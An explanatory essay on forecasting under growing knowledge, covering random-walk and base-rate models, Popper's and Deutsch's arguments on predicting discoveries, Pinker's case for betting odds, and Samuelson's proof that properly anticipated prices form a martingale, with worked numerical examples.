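# Forecasting While Knowledge Grows: When Random Walks and Base Rates Hold, and When They Fail

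## What do random walks and base rates assume stays the same?

A random walk is a series of numbers in which each value equals the one before it plus a step that nobody can predict from the earlier steps. A base rate is the frequency of an outcome among past cases that resemble the current one. Forecasters use random walks for quantities that change over time, such as share prices and exchange rates, and base rates for events that either happen or don't, such as a building project finishing late. Neither method requires understanding causes, but both require a record of the past and some reason to think that part of it will continue.

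Random walks and base rates both assume that something stays the same, which is a strange thing to rely on where knowledge keeps growing. A drug company's fortunes over the next twenty years depend on medicines that nobody has discovered yet, but a random walk still describes its share price rather well. *Stock Market Prediction* (Norton, 2019) recounts that the French mathematician Louis Bachelier proposed the model for markets in 1900, before Einstein's 1905 work on particles jostling in a liquid. Forecasters still use it as a benchmark for more complicated methods. A random walk needs less to stay the same than one might expect, which helps explain why it works despite inventions that nobody can foresee. A base rate needs something different to stay the same, and that condition is often harder to meet.

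### The coin-toss walk

Fowler's *The One-Dimensional Random Walk* works through the example of a person on a line who tosses a fair coin, taking one step forward for heads and one step back for tails. Two tosses allow four equally likely sequences. Two heads leave the walker at +2, two tails at −2, and the two mixed sequences back at the start. The average position is zero however long the walk goes on.

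A more useful quantity is how far from the start the walker typically ends up, in either direction. Squaring the distances removes the signs. After two tosses, the four equally likely squares are 4, 0, 0 and 4, which average 2. After five tosses, the squares average 5. The average squared distance always equals the number of tosses, n, because the final position is a sum of n terms, each +1 or −1. Squaring that sum gives n terms in which a toss is multiplied by itself, each equal to 1, plus cross terms in which two different tosses are multiplied together. Each cross term is +1 if the two tosses agree and −1 if they differ. Both are equally likely, so the cross terms average zero, leaving n. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of that average.

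After 100 tosses, the walker's expected position is the starting point, with a standard deviation of 10 steps. Fowler's exact figures are about an 8% chance of being at the starting point, a better than 70% chance of being within ten steps of it, and a well below 5% chance of being more than twenty steps away. Being far from the start doesn't make a step back towards it more likely, so a walker at +10 after 100 tosses has an expected position of +10 after the next 100.

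Walks like this look more orderly than they are. Norton retells a story in which Frederick Macaulay told a 1925 meeting of the American Statistical Association that he had plotted several thousand coin tosses, and that the graph had the trend lines and "resistance points" of a typical stock chart. A pattern on a chart is therefore poor evidence that the next step is predictable, though, as Norton notes, this doesn't prove that patterns in real charts are meaningless.

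### Drift, volatility and the square root of time

Real series don't move by exactly one unit, and many lean in one direction. The general form is

y(t) = y(t−1) + d + e(t)

Here y(t) is the present value and y(t−1) is the value one period earlier. The drift, d, is the average step, and e(t) is the unpredictable part of each step, which averages zero. The volatility is the standard deviation of the steps. In the coin-toss walk, the drift is 0 and the volatility is 1.

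In the strict definition of a random walk, the steps are independent of one another and all have the same probability distribution (Nau, 2014, *Notes on the random walk model*, Duke University course notes). Many people use the term more loosely, for any series whose past steps don't help predict the next one, even if the steps are larger in some years than in others.

As with coin tosses, the variances (squared standard deviations) of independent steps add up, so k steps have k times the variance of one step and √k times its standard deviation. Under this square-root-of-time rule, the margin of error for a forecast four months ahead is twice as wide as for one month ahead. The rule holds only if volatility stays steady, at least on average.

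Drift accumulates faster than uncertainty because it grows in proportion to k, while uncertainty grows with the square root of k. In Nau's figures, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose by an average of 0.57% a month between January 1950 and July 2009, with a standard deviation of 4.2%. Over a single month, the standard deviation is about seven times the drift. The two are equal after about 54 months, at roughly 31% each, and over longer periods, such as a decade, the drift is larger.

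The drift is also the harder of the two numbers to estimate. It is usually taken to be the average past step. Because the intermediate values cancel, this average is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps, so the values in between have no effect on it. With monthly noise of 4.2%, ten years of data leave a standard error of about 0.38 percentage points on a monthly drift of 0.57%. Nau points out that a ten-year sample beginning in late 1999, near the top of the dot-com boom, would have produced a negative drift and so a forecast of endless decline. The usual remedy is to add outside information, for instance that shares ought to return at least as much as a riskless loan.

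A martingale is a series whose expected next value, given everything known now, is its present value. This is a weaker condition than a random walk because it restricts only the average of the next value, not the rest of its distribution. If a gambler bets on a fair coin and doubles the stake after every loss, the gambler's fortune is a martingale, since each bet gains nothing on average. It isn't a strict random walk, because the size of each step depends on the last result. Norton uses this difference to argue that an efficient market, one whose prices already reflect the available information, need not produce a random walk.

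### Why a random walk is not a trend line with noise

Many people instead picture steady growth as a straight line with observations scattered around it. The two pictures can be hard to tell apart on a chart, but they lead to very different forecasts.

*The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models*, a set of lecture notes from Southern Methodist University, compares a simulated trend series with a simulated random walk. Both rise by 1 per period on average and have noise with a standard deviation of 2. The trend series keeps crossing its trend line, while the random walk wanders to one side and stays there for long stretches.

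Suppose that each series stands at 104 in period 100, when the line stands at 100. A forecaster who believes in the fixed trend predicts 101 for the next period, on the view that the extra 4 was passing noise. A forecaster who believes in the random walk predicts 105, because the extra 4 is now part of the level. In Nau's phrase, the walk's forecasts are always "re-anchored" on the last observed value. The margins of error separate as well. Using the formulas in the SMU notes, the 95% ranges come out as follows:

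| Periods ahead | Fixed trend with noise | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.9 | ±3.9 |
| 4 | ±3.9 | ±7.8 |
| 25 | ±3.9 | ±19.6 |
| 100 | ±3.9 | ±39.2 |

These ranges assume that the forecaster knows the slope exactly. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, calculate how much the error grows when the slope has to be estimated. For a random walk with step variance σ², a record of T periods and a forecast h periods ahead, the error variance is hσ²(1 + h/T). When the forecast horizon equals the length of the record, this is twice the variance with a known slope. With 100 periods of data and a horizon of 100, the variance is 200σ². The corresponding formula for a fixed trend gives about 1.3σ², where σ² is now the variance of the noise around the trend line.

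Choosing the wrong model can lead to serious errors that the computer output doesn't reveal. Clements and Hendry simulated random walks of 100 observations that grew by 2.5% a period, with a standard deviation of 5%, and fitted straight lines to them. The standard formula gave an uncertainty of about 0.04 percentage points for the estimated growth rate, but the estimates varied by about 0.51 points, twelve times as much.

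The wider range is not always the right one. In *Seeing into the Future*, Castle and Hendry forecast GDP from 1990 onwards with both models. The central forecasts were almost the same, and nearly all the outcomes up to 2016 fell inside the narrow range of the fixed trend. The random walk's range was too wide because the calculation ignored the relation between successive changes in GDP. Economists have argued for decades over which model suits such series. Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser reported evidence of random-walk behaviour in many of them in 1982, and Rudebusch (1992), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, reopened the question by recalculating how the tests behave in short samples. Clements and Hendry also grant that the two models often cannot be told apart using real data.

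### What may change in a random walk, and what may not

A process is stationary if its probabilities do not change over time. For example, a die has the same chance of landing on six today as it did last March. Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* gives a practical definition, in which the mean, the variance and the correlations between successive values stay constant. Most statistical forecasting methods assume that some transformation can make a series approximately stationary.

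A forecaster who uses a random walk assumes that its steps are stationary, meaning that they will keep the same drift, the same volatility and the same lack of any usable pattern. The level itself can change without limit because it has no normal value to return to. A share price could reach 400, for example, even if its past values all lie between 15 and 90.

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data. For example, when a train company rewrites its timetable, last year's arrival times describe a different service from the current one. *Detection of Structural Distortions in Functional Time Series*, a 2026 paper, describes such breaks as dividing a record into roughly stationary regimes. A break may change the average level, the size of the errors, or how successive values depend on one another.

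How much a break harms random-walk forecasts depends heavily on whether it changes the level or the drift. Suppose a walk has a drift of 1. If its level jumps by 10 once, one forecast misses by 10 and the next starts from the new level. If the drift changes from 1 to 2 and the forecaster doesn't notice, every one-step forecast is too low by 1 on average, and a forecast 25 steps ahead is too low by 25. Castle and Hendry make the same point by differencing, or replacing a series with its period-to-period changes. A jump in level then appears as one unusual value, while a change in the trend's slope appears as a permanent shift.

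*SynForecast* (2026), a paper on artificial data for testing forecasts, generated pairs of monthly series that were identical except for a sudden jump of three standard deviations in the level of one. It then applied a seasonal no-change forecast, which predicts that each month will repeat its value from a year earlier. The jump affected the forecast's accuracy only when it fell in the last year of the record.

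Small changes in drift cause forecast errors that are easy to miss. In an artificial example from Castle and Hendry, only a couple of growth rates fell above the forecast range, so a forecaster who checked growth alone would have seen little wrong. But the growth forecasts were slightly too low on average, and the errors accumulated until the implied levels were persistently too low.

Volatility can shift too. Nau forecast the dollar-euro exchange rate four weeks ahead from a starting value of 1.418. Ten years of daily data gave a 95% range of 1.350 to 1.486. Data from January 2008 onwards, a period that includes the financial crisis, gave a wider range of 1.306 to 1.530. The central forecast was the same both times, but the width of the range depended on a judgement about which past steps still resembled the coming ones.

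### Base rates and the pool they come from

Suppose a commuter's train has been late on 12 of the last 60 weekday mornings. The base rate of lateness is 20%, and the 60 mornings are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate that rate. Now suppose 6 of the 12 Mondays were late. For next Monday, this narrower class gives 50%. Both rates are calculated correctly, but arithmetic alone can't determine which class to use. A narrower class also has fewer cases, so its frequency is less reliable.

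Whichever class the commuter picks, using its frequency as a forecast also assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Suppose the commuter writes each morning's result on a card and shuffles the cards. If the shuffle loses nothing useful, the mornings are exchangeable, and tomorrow can be treated as one more card from the same pack. But if all 12 late trains had come in the last three weeks, shuffling would hide their timing, the most important fact in the record, and 20% would be a bad forecast for tomorrow.

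Exchangeability is weaker than independence. If someone draws marbles from a bag without knowing its mix of colours, and returns each marble before drawing again, each draw gives some information about the mix. The draws are therefore not independent for that person, but their order doesn't matter. Conversely, any exchangeable sequence that could continue forever behaves like repeated draws from one pool of unknown composition. Counting past cases can therefore help predict the next one, because the counts are evidence about what is in the pool.

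If order carries no information, a base rate also gives the same forecast however far ahead the event is, such as 20% for both tomorrow's train and the train two years from now. A random walk has growing uncertainty about the level built in as the horizon lengthens, but a forecaster using a base rate has to add that uncertainty by hand, which is easy to forget.

Forecasting with a random walk is similar to using a base rate. Nau observes that fitting a random walk amounts to taking the differences of a series and forecasting them by their average. In the strict version the steps are themselves exchangeable, so the forecaster is using a kind of base rate for changes rather than for whole outcomes. A new medicine that doubles a company's value can be included as one more large step in the random walk. But the medicine can make a base rate misleading if that rate was calculated from the deaths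 of patients who never had the drug. Average age at death in London was about 45 in the 1860s and is close to 80 today, and a forecaster in 1865 could not have found the later figure by counting deaths more carefully.

New knowledge can change a random walk's drift or volatility, or the pool of cases behind a base rate. Knowledge here includes scientific findings and the technologies people build from them, as well as methods, such as a better way to run a hospital ward or a building site, and policies, such as a central bank's rule for setting interest rates. A forecaster will usually have to decide whether such a change has happened before there are many new observations to go on.

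## If future knowledge cannot be predicted, can its effects be given probabilities?

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge makes the future course of human history unpredictable, for purely logical reasons. If he was right, no one in 1865 could have worked out what medicine was about to do to the death rate. But a forecaster who can't name a discovery might still be able to estimate how much difference discoveries will make, and attach a probability to the estimate. Popper's argument doesn't rule this out. The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper's philosophy, thinks even this is impossible in most important cases.

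### Popper's argument, step by step

Popper's target was historicism, his name for the belief that social science should aim to predict history and can do so by finding the laws or trends behind it. Marxism was a leading example, since Marxists held that economic laws would bring down capitalism and put socialism in its place. Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, takes Popper's side against very long-range forecasting and quotes the argument in full. It has five steps:

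1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody, therefore, can predict the future course of history.
4. It follows that there can be no theory of history that supports predictions in the way theoretical physics does.
5. Historicism therefore has the wrong aim, and it collapses.

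Step 1 is an observation about the world rather than a truth of logic, though it is hard to deny. Popper thought that even people who see ideas as by-products of material conditions had to accept it. Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, defends the argument against some of its critics but concludes that the argument itself rests on a weak form of historicism. One possible reason is that anyone who says knowledge will keep growing and shaping events is making a general claim about how history runs, and the evidence for that claim is that history has run that way so far.

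Popper called step 2 the decisive one. In brief, he argued that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could write out next century's physics now would already know it, so it would not be future knowledge. He gave the full proof in a later book, *The Open Universe*, and credited the technique to Alan Turing, who suggested it to him around 1950.

The short reason may be true only by definition. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* compares it to a professor telling a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the right answer to a question they don't know the right answer to. That is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, defining future knowledge as whatever people don't know yet doesn't show that there will be any. The article considers it a good bet that there will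 be, but only because of experience. Popper's own sentence allows for the possibility that there won't be, since it begins "if there is such a thing as growing human knowledge". If the objection succeeds, Popper can't claim to have proved something about history by logic alone, but this matters very little in practice because hardly anyone expects discovery to stop.

A more damaging question is what "predict" means in step 2. The same article mentions people who foresaw television early in the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. A simpler case is a coin toss tomorrow. Nobody knows today how the coin will land, but anyone can list the two things that people may know tomorrow and give each a probability of one half. Popper's short reason shows that a forecaster can't state the content of a discovery in advance, but not that a forecaster can't give a discovery a probability.

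Popper didn't intend step 3 to rule out every forecast about society. He wrote that the argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that growing knowledge may influence them. Economists could still predict that certain things would happen under certain conditions. *Popper and the Course of History* adds that even if nobody can know all the important developments to come, somebody might know one of them, for instance that capitalism is doomed. McDonough, in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, disagrees about Marx, whose theory he treats as a model case of what Popper refuted. But he thinks the argument doesn't refute the theory of Oswald Spengler, the German writer who held that civilisations grow and decay rather like organisms. McDonough summarises Popper as saying that unforeseen advances in knowledge *might* thwart any prediction of human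 development. That is a good reason not to be certain of a forecast, but a weaker reason for refusing to give it a probability, since giving a forecast a probability of 80% already allows that it might fail.

Steps 4 and 5 depend on the difference between laws and trends. Popper thought the central mistake of historicism was to treat trends as laws, which hold whatever the conditions. Astronomers can predict that Halley's comet will return in 2061, to use Masrani's example, because gravity works the same way everywhere and always. No such law keeps the price of bitcoin rising, so a rise can stop at any time. Critics such as the economist Julian Simon argued that *The Population Bomb*, which forecast famines in the 1970s, treated a trend as a law by projecting population growth forward and leaving out technological and social progress.

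By this standard, the drift of a random walk is a trend. Masrani objects only to extending trends arbitrarily far, and a random-walk forecast at least becomes less certain the further ahead it extends. It also depends on future steps having the same distribution as past ones. A forecaster who states this condition is making the kind of conditional prediction that Popper allowed.

How much Popper rules out also depends on how exact a prediction has to be. Lohse (2025), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, rejects three other arguments that social events are unpredictable in principle, including one from chaos theory. He takes the question to be whether anyone can predict social events roughly, with a certain probability, since no philosopher of social science expects to predict in fine detail what a group will do on a given day. One of his examples is a model by the economist Thomas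 Schelling, in which two types of agent live on a grid and each is content unless too many of its neighbours, say more than 70%, are of the other type. Nobody can deduce the final pattern directly from these rules, but a computer running the model keeps producing segregated neighbourhoods, so an observer can foresee the overall pattern without working out in advance which agents will move where. However, the agents in Schelling's model never invent anything, and the rules stay fixed throughout.

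### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

Deutsch, who pioneered the theory of quantum computers, argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that the future of civilisation is unknowable because people have yet to create the knowledge that will affect it. In Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch gives the example of someone in 1900 forecasting future energy production. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and didn't know it could be used to produce energy. The forecaster couldn't have given nuclear power even a small probability, because nobody had thought of it yet.

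Even if the forecaster of 1900 had somehow known that nuclear power was coming, they could still have wrongly concluded that the world would burn much less fossil fuel from about 1950 and that carbon dioxide wouldn't build up in the air. In Deutsch's account, nuclear power didn't have this effect because an environmental movement stigmatised it. Knowing about one discovery in advance doesn't necessarily improve a forecast if the discovery's effects depend on later ideas, which may be political or moral rather than scientific.

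Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction* concludes that meaningful probabilities seem to be out of reach where nobody can list the possible outcomes beforehand. Probabilities divide up the chances among the members of such a list, called a sample space. People can write one for a coin toss but, the article argues, not for inventions. Listing combinations of existing goods isn't enough, because inventors find uses for old things that nobody had in mind. In evolution, too, old organs gain new uses. Some early bony fish had lungs that supplied oxygen and also happened to affect how well the fish floated, and those lungs later evolved into swim bladders.

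Deutsch doesn't reject all forecasting. He distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims knowledge that no existing explanation can supply. He considers an explanation good if it is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to explain. He likes an argument from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, written when nobody knew whether there was land at the South Pole. Without counting continents elsewhere, Verne reasoned that there must be land there, because the southern seas had more icebergs than the northern ones, and icebergs break off glaciers, which form on land.

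Deutsch also praises a book that predicted, from weaknesses in the Soviet system, that the Soviet Union would not survive until 1984. It broke up in 1991. He evidently allows some forecasts about whole societies if an explanation supports them. But he chose both examples after the outcomes were known. Learning how far to trust explanatory forecasts would require counting the failures too, which would produce a base rate.

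Deutsch accepts past frequencies as a guide to probabilities only where there is a good explanation of the physical process that produces them. Shuffling is such a process, so a card player can work out how the chance of a fourth ace changes after three have appeared. He thinks frequencies mislead more often than not, most of all where the stakes are high. He accepts that astronomers can work out how likely something from the asteroid belt is to strike the Earth over the next thousand years, but denies that they can do so for objects from the Oort cloud, a distant region of comets, or from elsewhere in the galaxy. He also rejects Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century.

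Even astronomical predictions assume that people leave things alone. Deutsch notes that our descendants might one day want to move Mars and learn how to do it. That is a remote worry for now, because it would take an extreme change in the human condition, but people are already altering the atmosphere. A forecaster therefore has to judge how much an outcome depends on knowledge that people may create before the forecast falls due. In a society where little changes, the outcome may depend very little on new knowledge. Deutsch imagines someone halfway through the life of a 400-year empire who predicts that later generations will suffer the same diseases, and who is right until the empire falls. In a society that keeps creating knowledge, he says, the future is opaque even if the society survives.

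Deutsch has sometimes made the kind of prediction he rejects. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay on *The Beginning of Infinity*, quotes his forecast that illness and old age will be cured soon, "certainly within the next few lifetimes". When Walker raised the passage, Deutsch replied that if he had put a date on it, it was a prophecy and a mistake. He would defend only the weaker claim that nothing in known biology sets a fixed limit to human life. The essay also reports that, in a conversation with the economist Robin Hanson, he called forecasting things such as share prices "morally required". That is hard to reconcile with a general ban on probabilities. It fits better with a requirement the essay attributes to him elsewhere, that anyone who relies on a base rate should explain why it still applies despite discoveries nobody has predicted.

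### Pinker's reply: people can bet

In a 2023 conversation, *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Walker asked whether it makes sense to give a probability that AI will cause human extinction. Deutsch answered that such a number describes the contents of someone's mind and has nothing to do with "the real probability, which is unknowable", of an event that vast numbers of unknown forces will affect. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in favor of using numbers.

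Pinker granted that people may as well pick numbers at random where their ignorance is "spectacular". In other cases he thought it reasonable to give probabilities, because people can bet on them. He had been following a market on whether the president of Harvard would have to resign by the end of the year, in which the price of a $1 bet rose and fell with events. Over many bets, people make or lose money according to how well their confidence matches the world. If they are well calibrated, the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Pinker added that in Philip Tetlock's research, forecasters who use numbers regularly do better than newspaper pundits.

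Deutsch agreed with much of this but described it differently. He said prediction markets let people make money from knowledge that others lack. He had once bought shares in Apple when everyone seemed to expect it to go bankrupt, because he thought he knew something they didn't. The strength of his feelings was irrelevant, since a person can be terrified of a bet and still have good reason to make it. He doubted that betting teaches people to think clearly, given how gamblers behave. He also thought pundits were easy to beat, because anyone with a deep explanation of the markets would be getting rich instead of writing columns. Asked to choose, he said he would back explanations over extrapolated trends, but added that extrapolating trends is "also a kind of explanatory knowledge, at least in some cases".

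That last remark brings the two closer than their language suggests. Much of their remaining disagreement is about the word "probability". Deutsch uses it for a property of a physical process, such as shuffling cards, while Pinker uses it for a degree of confidence, which can be tested against a record of results. Both could be right about the Harvard market. It may be that nobody could know the physical chance, if there was one, that a university president would resign, and that events the market priced at 70 cents still happened about 70% of the time. For most decisions, that match between price and frequency would be enough. Deutsch's account of markets is consistent with such a match, because a successful bettor may know, among other things, how often events of a certain kind occur.

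Betting records are less useful for the cases that worry Deutsch most. A record contains only settled questions, so it shows how forecasters coped with the discoveries made before those questions were settled. The Harvard question had to be settled within the year, which left little time for unforeseen ideas to affect the outcome. Nobody can build a similar record for forecasts of energy supply a century ahead, because it would require outcomes from many separate centuries.

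### Are all predictions about people prophecies?

Some of Deutsch's admirers go further than he does. Brett Hall, whose podcast explains Deutsch's ideas, wrote in a Twitter exchange in 2023 that "All predictions involving people [are] prophesies". If that were true, a builder could learn nothing about the next project from a record of late ones. Masrani argues in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* that Hall is wrong about both people and Popper.

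On Popper, Masrani has the better of it. Step 3 refers to the future course of human history, which is a much narrower subject than everything people do. Later in the same book, Popper lists statements about society that he thought researchers could put to the test. He phrased each as something that people cannot do, among them:

- introduce tariffs on farm goods and at the same time reduce the cost of living;
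- have full employment without inflation;
- run a centrally planned society with prices that do the main work of competitive prices;
- carry out a political reform without some unwanted repercussions;
- make a revolution without causing a reaction;
- give someone power over others without tempting that person to misuse it.

Popper offered these as examples of the right form and didn't vouch for the evidence behind them. He also described new sales taxes and new kinds of insurance as small social experiments. People learn from them by comparing the results with what they expected. Masrani points out that without expected results, nobody could run such experiments or discover that a policy had been a mistake.

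Masrani illustrates the boundary with two forecasts by Javier Milei, the economist elected president of Argentina in November 2023. In one paper, Milei wrote that unless confidence recovered strongly, lifting the country's currency controls would push inflation to about 150% in a good case and 450% in a bad one. Other people can check this forecast because it specifies a condition and a result. In another paper, Milei expected technological progress to lead to an "economic singularity" of radical abundance, but gave no date. Masrani puts this second forecast among the claims about the course of history that Popper ruled out.

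His logical argument against Hall is less convincing. He says that if every prediction about people had to be wrong, a forecaster could reverse each prediction and be right, which is a contradiction. This shows that some predictions about people come true, but Hall can accept that. Hall may mean that the forecaster never has a good reason for the prediction, even when it comes true.

Popper's list also helps base rates less than it might seem to, because it covers only what cannot happen and gives no frequencies. Masrani fills this gap with statistics, arguing that physicists too have to work under conditions that change from one experiment to the next. During the solar eclipse of 1919, astronomers tested Einstein's theory by measuring how far the sun's gravity shifted the apparent positions of seven stars. They combined measurements that didn't quite agree and arrived at 1.98 arcseconds,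 give or take 0.12. Masrani writes that it doesn't much matter whether such noise comes from our own actions or something else, so long as there are techniques for handling it.

Averaging reduces errors that scatter around a stable value, such as the true shift of a star's position. But when we forecast a changing society, the value itself can move, as when a new drug halves the death rate from a disease, and averaging can't correct for that.

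### The content of discoveries and their total effect

Popper's argument establishes only that people can't know what future discoveries will be. They may still be able to estimate how often discoveries will come, how large their effects will be, or how those effects will add up. Similarly, an insurance company can set a premium without knowing which houses will burn down next year.

An invented example shows how this could work for discoveries. Suppose that useful discoveries reach an industry at random times, independently of one another, at an average rate of four a year. Each adds 1 point on average to an index of the industry's performance, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average gain per year is then 4 points. If the number of discoveries follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a steady average rate, the variance of the yearly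 gain is

rate × (average size² + variance of size) = 4 × (1 + 1) = 8

The standard deviation is the square root of 8, or about 2.8 points. Over 25 years, the expected gain is 100 points and the variance is 200, which gives a standard deviation of about 14 and a 95% range of about 72 to 128 points. This is a random walk with a drift of 4 and a volatility of 2.8, and we can calculate it without naming any of the discoveries.

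The example also answers part of the objection about sample spaces. Nobody can list the inventions in advance, but everyone knows what values the index could take. A train is likewise either late or on time, even if it is late for a reason nobody has ever thought of. In his interview with Deutsch, Walker drew on work by Ken Binmore and Leonard Savage to distinguish "small worlds", where people can plan for what might happen before they act, from "large worlds", where they have to deal with events as they arise. Walker named high finance as a large world, in which it makes no sense to apply Bayesian decision theory, the standard method of choosing between actions by weighing the probabilities of their outcomes. Yet the random walk has had its best-known success in high finance. Evidently, people can make a useful probability model of price changes without being able to list the causes.

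We can list every result without knowing how likely each one is. In the invented industry, the probabilities came from assuming that the rate of discovery would stay at four a year, that effects would be about as large as before, and that the discoveries would be independent. Deutsch has grounds for doubting all three assumptions.

The first problem is that a record of past discoveries may not show how large their effects can be. Suppose that one discovery in a thousand adds 500 points instead of the usual 1 or so. If about 100 discoveries arrive in 25 years, there is roughly a 90% chance that a 25-year record contains none of these giant discoveries. A forecaster with that record would calculate a range of about 72 to 128 points for the next 25 years. But there would be about a 10% chance of at least one giant discovery in that time, which would take the total to around 600 or more. Nuclear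 power could have been a discovery of this sort for someone forecasting energy in 1900.

The rate of discovery may change too, so a forecaster can't simply count past discoveries per decade and carry the figure forward. Walker asked Deutsch and Pinker about the slowdown in scientific and technological progress since about 1970. Deutsch blamed a research culture that rewards small advances over fundamental ones. He denied that the easy discoveries were running out, because a fundamental discovery creates new problems to work on. Quantum computing, for example, couldn't have existed as a field before quantum theory and computers did. Pinker suspected that harder problems and cultural changes had both played a part. If Deutsch is right, the rate depends on people's ideas about how to do research, which are part of the knowledge that nobody can foresee. If easy discoveries do run out, the rate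 will fall even if those ideas stay the same.

In both cases the order of the discoveries carries information, so they aren't exchangeable. Nick Bostrom pictures inventions as balls drawn from an urn, some of them deadly. Deutsch objects on similar grounds that each beneficial discovery reduces the number of deadly ones left.

Finally, effects may not simply add up. In the 1900 example, the environmental movement prevented much of the reduction in carbon dioxide that nuclear power might have achieved. Discoveries can also strengthen one another's effects, or come in clusters because one makes the next ones possible.

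The harm from getting the average wrong grows quickly with the horizon. Suppose the yearly noise in the invented industry stays at 2.8 points, but the drift for the whole period is unknown and equally likely to be 2 or 6. Over one year, the unknown drift adds a standard deviation of 2 points, which is smaller than the noise and hard to notice. Over 25 years it adds 50 points, compared with 14 from the noise, and over a century it adds 200, compared with 28. Deutsch's objection is therefore much stronger against a 100-year forecast than against a one-year forecast, even if the same model produced both.

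The distinction between content and total effect is most useful when many discoveries contribute to a quantity that people already measure, no single discovery dominates, and the forecast period is short compared with the record. It doesn't help with a question that depends on one particular idea. Someone in 1900 who had never heard of uranium could have given a range for the future price of lighting, though perhaps a poor one, but no one could have given a range for the number of nuclear power stations.

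Deutsch would still want to know why the old rate and sizes should continue. A long run of successful forecasts wouldn't satisfy him, since he denies that the future must resemble the past. That standard is too strict for everyday purposes, where a method that has kept working through many earlier discoveries deserves more trust than an untested one. But he is right to ask for an explanation, and it need not mention the discoveries. For asteroids, the explanation is the laws of motion and what astronomers know about the belt. For a share price, it would have to show why surprising news, whatever it turns out to be, moves the price in steps that traders couldn't have predicted.

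## Why can share prices follow a random walk while knowledge keeps growing?

Share prices can follow something close to a random walk because investors pay for discoveries before anyone makes them. If investors expect a company to find a new medicine, they bid up its shares now. The discovery later moves the price only to the extent that it is better or worse than they expected, and nobody can predict which it will be. In 1965 the American economist Paul Samuelson turned this idea into a short proof in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. The proof relies on probabilities that investors may not have, which is close to Deutsch's complaint about forecasting in general. A later argument reaches part of the same conclusion without using probabilities.

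### From Bachelier's model to an explanation

Bachelier's 1900 thesis described prices statistically. In *Game-Theoretic Probability in Finance* (2001), Shafer and Vovk recount that he assumed the steps of his random walk followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, partly because each step adds up many smaller ones with many independent causes. He noticed that a price that moves this way can drop below zero, even though a shareholder can't lose more than the price of the shares. The usual fix is to apply the model to the logarithm of the price, so that the steps are roughly percentage changes instead of dollar amounts. The astrophysicist M. F. Maury Osborne published the first detailed study of this version in 1959. By then economists were having to rediscover the subject, because mathematicians had ignored Bachelier's work on finance.

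"Many independent causes" is a weak explanation of why share prices follow a random walk, because it fits too many other things. Delcey's *Samuelson vs Fama on the Efficient Market Hypothesis* quotes an example Samuelson used to make this point, in which a monopolist sells at a fixed price to customers whose demand varies for many small, unconnected reasons. The quantity sold may well behave like a random walk, although nobody is competing or trying to anticipate anything. An explanation of share prices should start from what traders know and want.

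Eugene Fama, an economist at the University of Chicago, published one such explanation in the same year. He supposed that some traders are good at estimating what a company is worth and others at finding patterns in past prices. If prices strayed from underlying values in any regular way, one of the groups would profit from the error and so remove it. The remaining errors would be as likely to make prices too high as too low. Fama argued mainly from data, while Samuelson reached his result by deduction alone.

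### Samuelson's proof

Samuelson began with futures, contracts to buy or sell a commodity on a fixed later date at a price agreed now. On the day a wheat contract falls due, its price must equal the price of wheat, since otherwise traders could profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the other. Before that day, when nobody knows what wheat will cost, Samuelson assumed that traders bid the contract to the average of the possible wheat prices on the due date, weighted by their probability given everything the traders know.

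Write X for the price of wheat on the final day, p(t) for the price of the contract today, and I(t) for everything traders know today. E[X | I(t)] means the expected value of X given that knowledge. Samuelson's assumption, applied today and again tomorrow, is

p(t) = E[X | I(t)]

p(t+1) = E[X | I(t+1)]

To find what traders today should expect tomorrow's price to be, take the expected value of the second line given today's knowledge:

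E[p(t+1) | I(t)] = E[ E[X | I(t+1)] | I(t) ] = E[X | I(t)] = p(t)

The middle step uses the law of iterated expectations, which says that the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, weighted by probability, equals today's forecast. Suppose a trader expects wheat to cost $5 but feels sure that by tomorrow she will expect $6. Then she already has reason to expect $6. She can consistently think that tomorrow's forecast may be $4 or $6 only if the weighted average is $5. The law can fail if she forgets something overnight or interprets tomorrow's news with different probabilities from those she holds today.

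The expected change in price is therefore zero, which makes the price a martingale. Past prices are part of what traders know, so no pattern in them can help predict the average next change. In Samuelson's summary, successive price changes are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent.

Investors also want a return for waiting and taking risks. Samuelson allowed for this by replacing the average gain of zero with a constant average percentage gain. Investors who want 5% a year will pay about $95.24 today for something with an expected value of $100 in a year, so its price drifts upward on average. In 1973 he extended the result from futures to shares, using the expected stream of dividends instead of the price of wheat.

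### A drug trial in one step and in two

Suppose a small firm has one drug in trials. Each share will be worth $100 if the drug works and $10 if it doesn't, and investors put the chance of success at 20%. Ignoring interest, they will pay

0.2 × $100 + 0.8 × $10 = $28

When the result arrives, the price either rises by $72 or falls by $18. The expected change is zero, because the 20% chance of a $72 rise adds $14.40 to the average and the 80% chance of an $18 fall subtracts $14.40. Everyone knows that the price is about to move sharply and that a fall is four times as likely as a rise. But a trader who bets on a fall gains nothing on average, because the occasional $72 losses cancel out the more frequent $18 gains.

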